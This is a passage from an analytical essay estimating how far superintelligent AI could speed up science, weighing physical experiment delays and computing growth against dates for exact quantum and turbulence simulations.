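In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed the speed of the outside world among the limits on what AI can do, but still expected very fast progress in biology. Reed gives his estimate as 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade, or research five to ten times as fast. By the formula, this is possible only if unavoidable physical steps take up no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the time biologists now need. A year-long drug trial would fit within that limit only if the whole programme now takes at least five to ten years. Many drugs do take that long to develop, but they usually need several trials in sequence, so AI would have to shorten or replace some of them.

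*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also says a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. It estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 1,000-fold if thinking were the only constraint, or 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

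The extra factor of ten is an assumption, though. If experiments impose a fixed delay, as in the formula, no amount of extra thinking can remove it. Forethought's stronger argument is that the delay would shrink. With so much intelligence available, people and AI systems would design far better experiments and study the results in much more detail. People could move into laboratory work, managed by AI scientists, and robots could take over later. Good simulations could replace some physical experiments in biochemistry, materials science and robotics.

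Forethought also points out that overall progress is an average, so the slowest fields don't hold back the rest. A century's worth of progress could come mainly from mathematics, computer science and fields that already rely on simulation, even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a fair point about technology in general, but it doesn't contradict the claim that physical technology will advance at the pace of real tests, because most of that progress could happen in other fields.

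### Dates for exact simulators

Computing power has grown steadily enough to estimate roughly when some simulators could become possible. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same growth rate for the computing power available to run AI models.

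Each extra two-state particle doubles the memory an exact quantum simulation needs. If memory also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, such simulations can add log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, particles a year. At that rate, going from the 2025 record of 50 particles to 300 would take about 190 years, until roughly 2215.

The growth can't last that long. In less than 90 years, the simulation would reach 166 particles, and its list of amplitudes would have about as many entries as the Earth has atoms. Forethought expects the largest AI training runs to grow only about 10,000-fold more before they reach limits on power and other resources. The same growth in memory would add only 13 particles. So ordinary computers would not be able to exactly simulate a general system of 300 particles, even after superintelligence.

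Turbulence is a more hopeful case, because the computing needed to simulate it grows less steeply. In 2000 the aerodynamicist Philippe Spalart forecast that a computer would first be able to resolve every eddy around an aircraft in about 2080, in an exceptionally demanding calculation, with routine use coming later. He assumed that computers would become five times as fast every five years, which would make them 3,125 times as fast by 2025. The fastest scientific computer became about 370,000 times as fast over that period.

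If the rest of his estimate is right, computers need to become 420,000 times as fast as they are now. The speed of the fastest scientific computer has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2013, and at that rate computers would reach the required speed in about 2065. At 2.5 times a year, they would reach it in about 2040. The earlier date is doubtful because the 2.5 figure is for AI calculations, which use less precise arithmetic than most flow simulations. It also requires growth well beyond Forethought's 10,000-fold limit.

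### What better algorithms could change

A superintelligence might find much better methods of simulation, but how much they helped would depend on the problem. A method that made exact quantum simulations a thousand times less demanding would let them include only ten more particles. The same improvement for air flow would bring Spalart's date forward by about 20 years at the slower rate of computer growth.

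Methods that avoid the exact calculation can save far more. Spalart expected large-eddy simulation, which calculates only the bigger eddies, to be ready for a whole wing in about 2045. In 2021 Konrad Goc and colleagues used it to simulate a realistic airliner preparing to land, in less than a day per run. They used better formulas for the air close to the aircraft's surface and a much coarser grid than Spalart had thought necessary. Exact simulations would need about another 77 years to grow from 50 particles to the 152 qubits of the FeMo-cofactor model, but Zhai and colleagues have already handled that model by approximation.

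Quantum computers would not need to store the list of amplitudes. IBM said in 2025 that it aimed to deliver a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 by 2033. The company may miss these targets, but if it meets them, statistically correct simulations of some systems of 300 particles could arrive in the 2030s, nearly two centuries before ordinary computers would reach that size at their present rate of growth.

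No algorithm can supply a measurement that nobody has made. A superintelligence with an excellent program for simulating air flow would still need to measure the shape of the wing as the factory built it.

Most forecasts for AI are earlier than those for simulations that fully resolve air flow. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. *METR Time Horizons* took the rapid growth in early 2026 to suggest a median of three years until AGI. Forethought thinks AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one. None of these milestones is superintelligence, but if the forecasts are roughly right, a narrow superintelligence could arrive before anyone can simulate every eddy around an aircraft.

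If superintelligence came first, it could help develop an accurate simulator sooner by improving algorithms and chip designs. More computing would also require new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Part of the wait for a better simulator would therefore be for construction that the simulator could not yet speed up.
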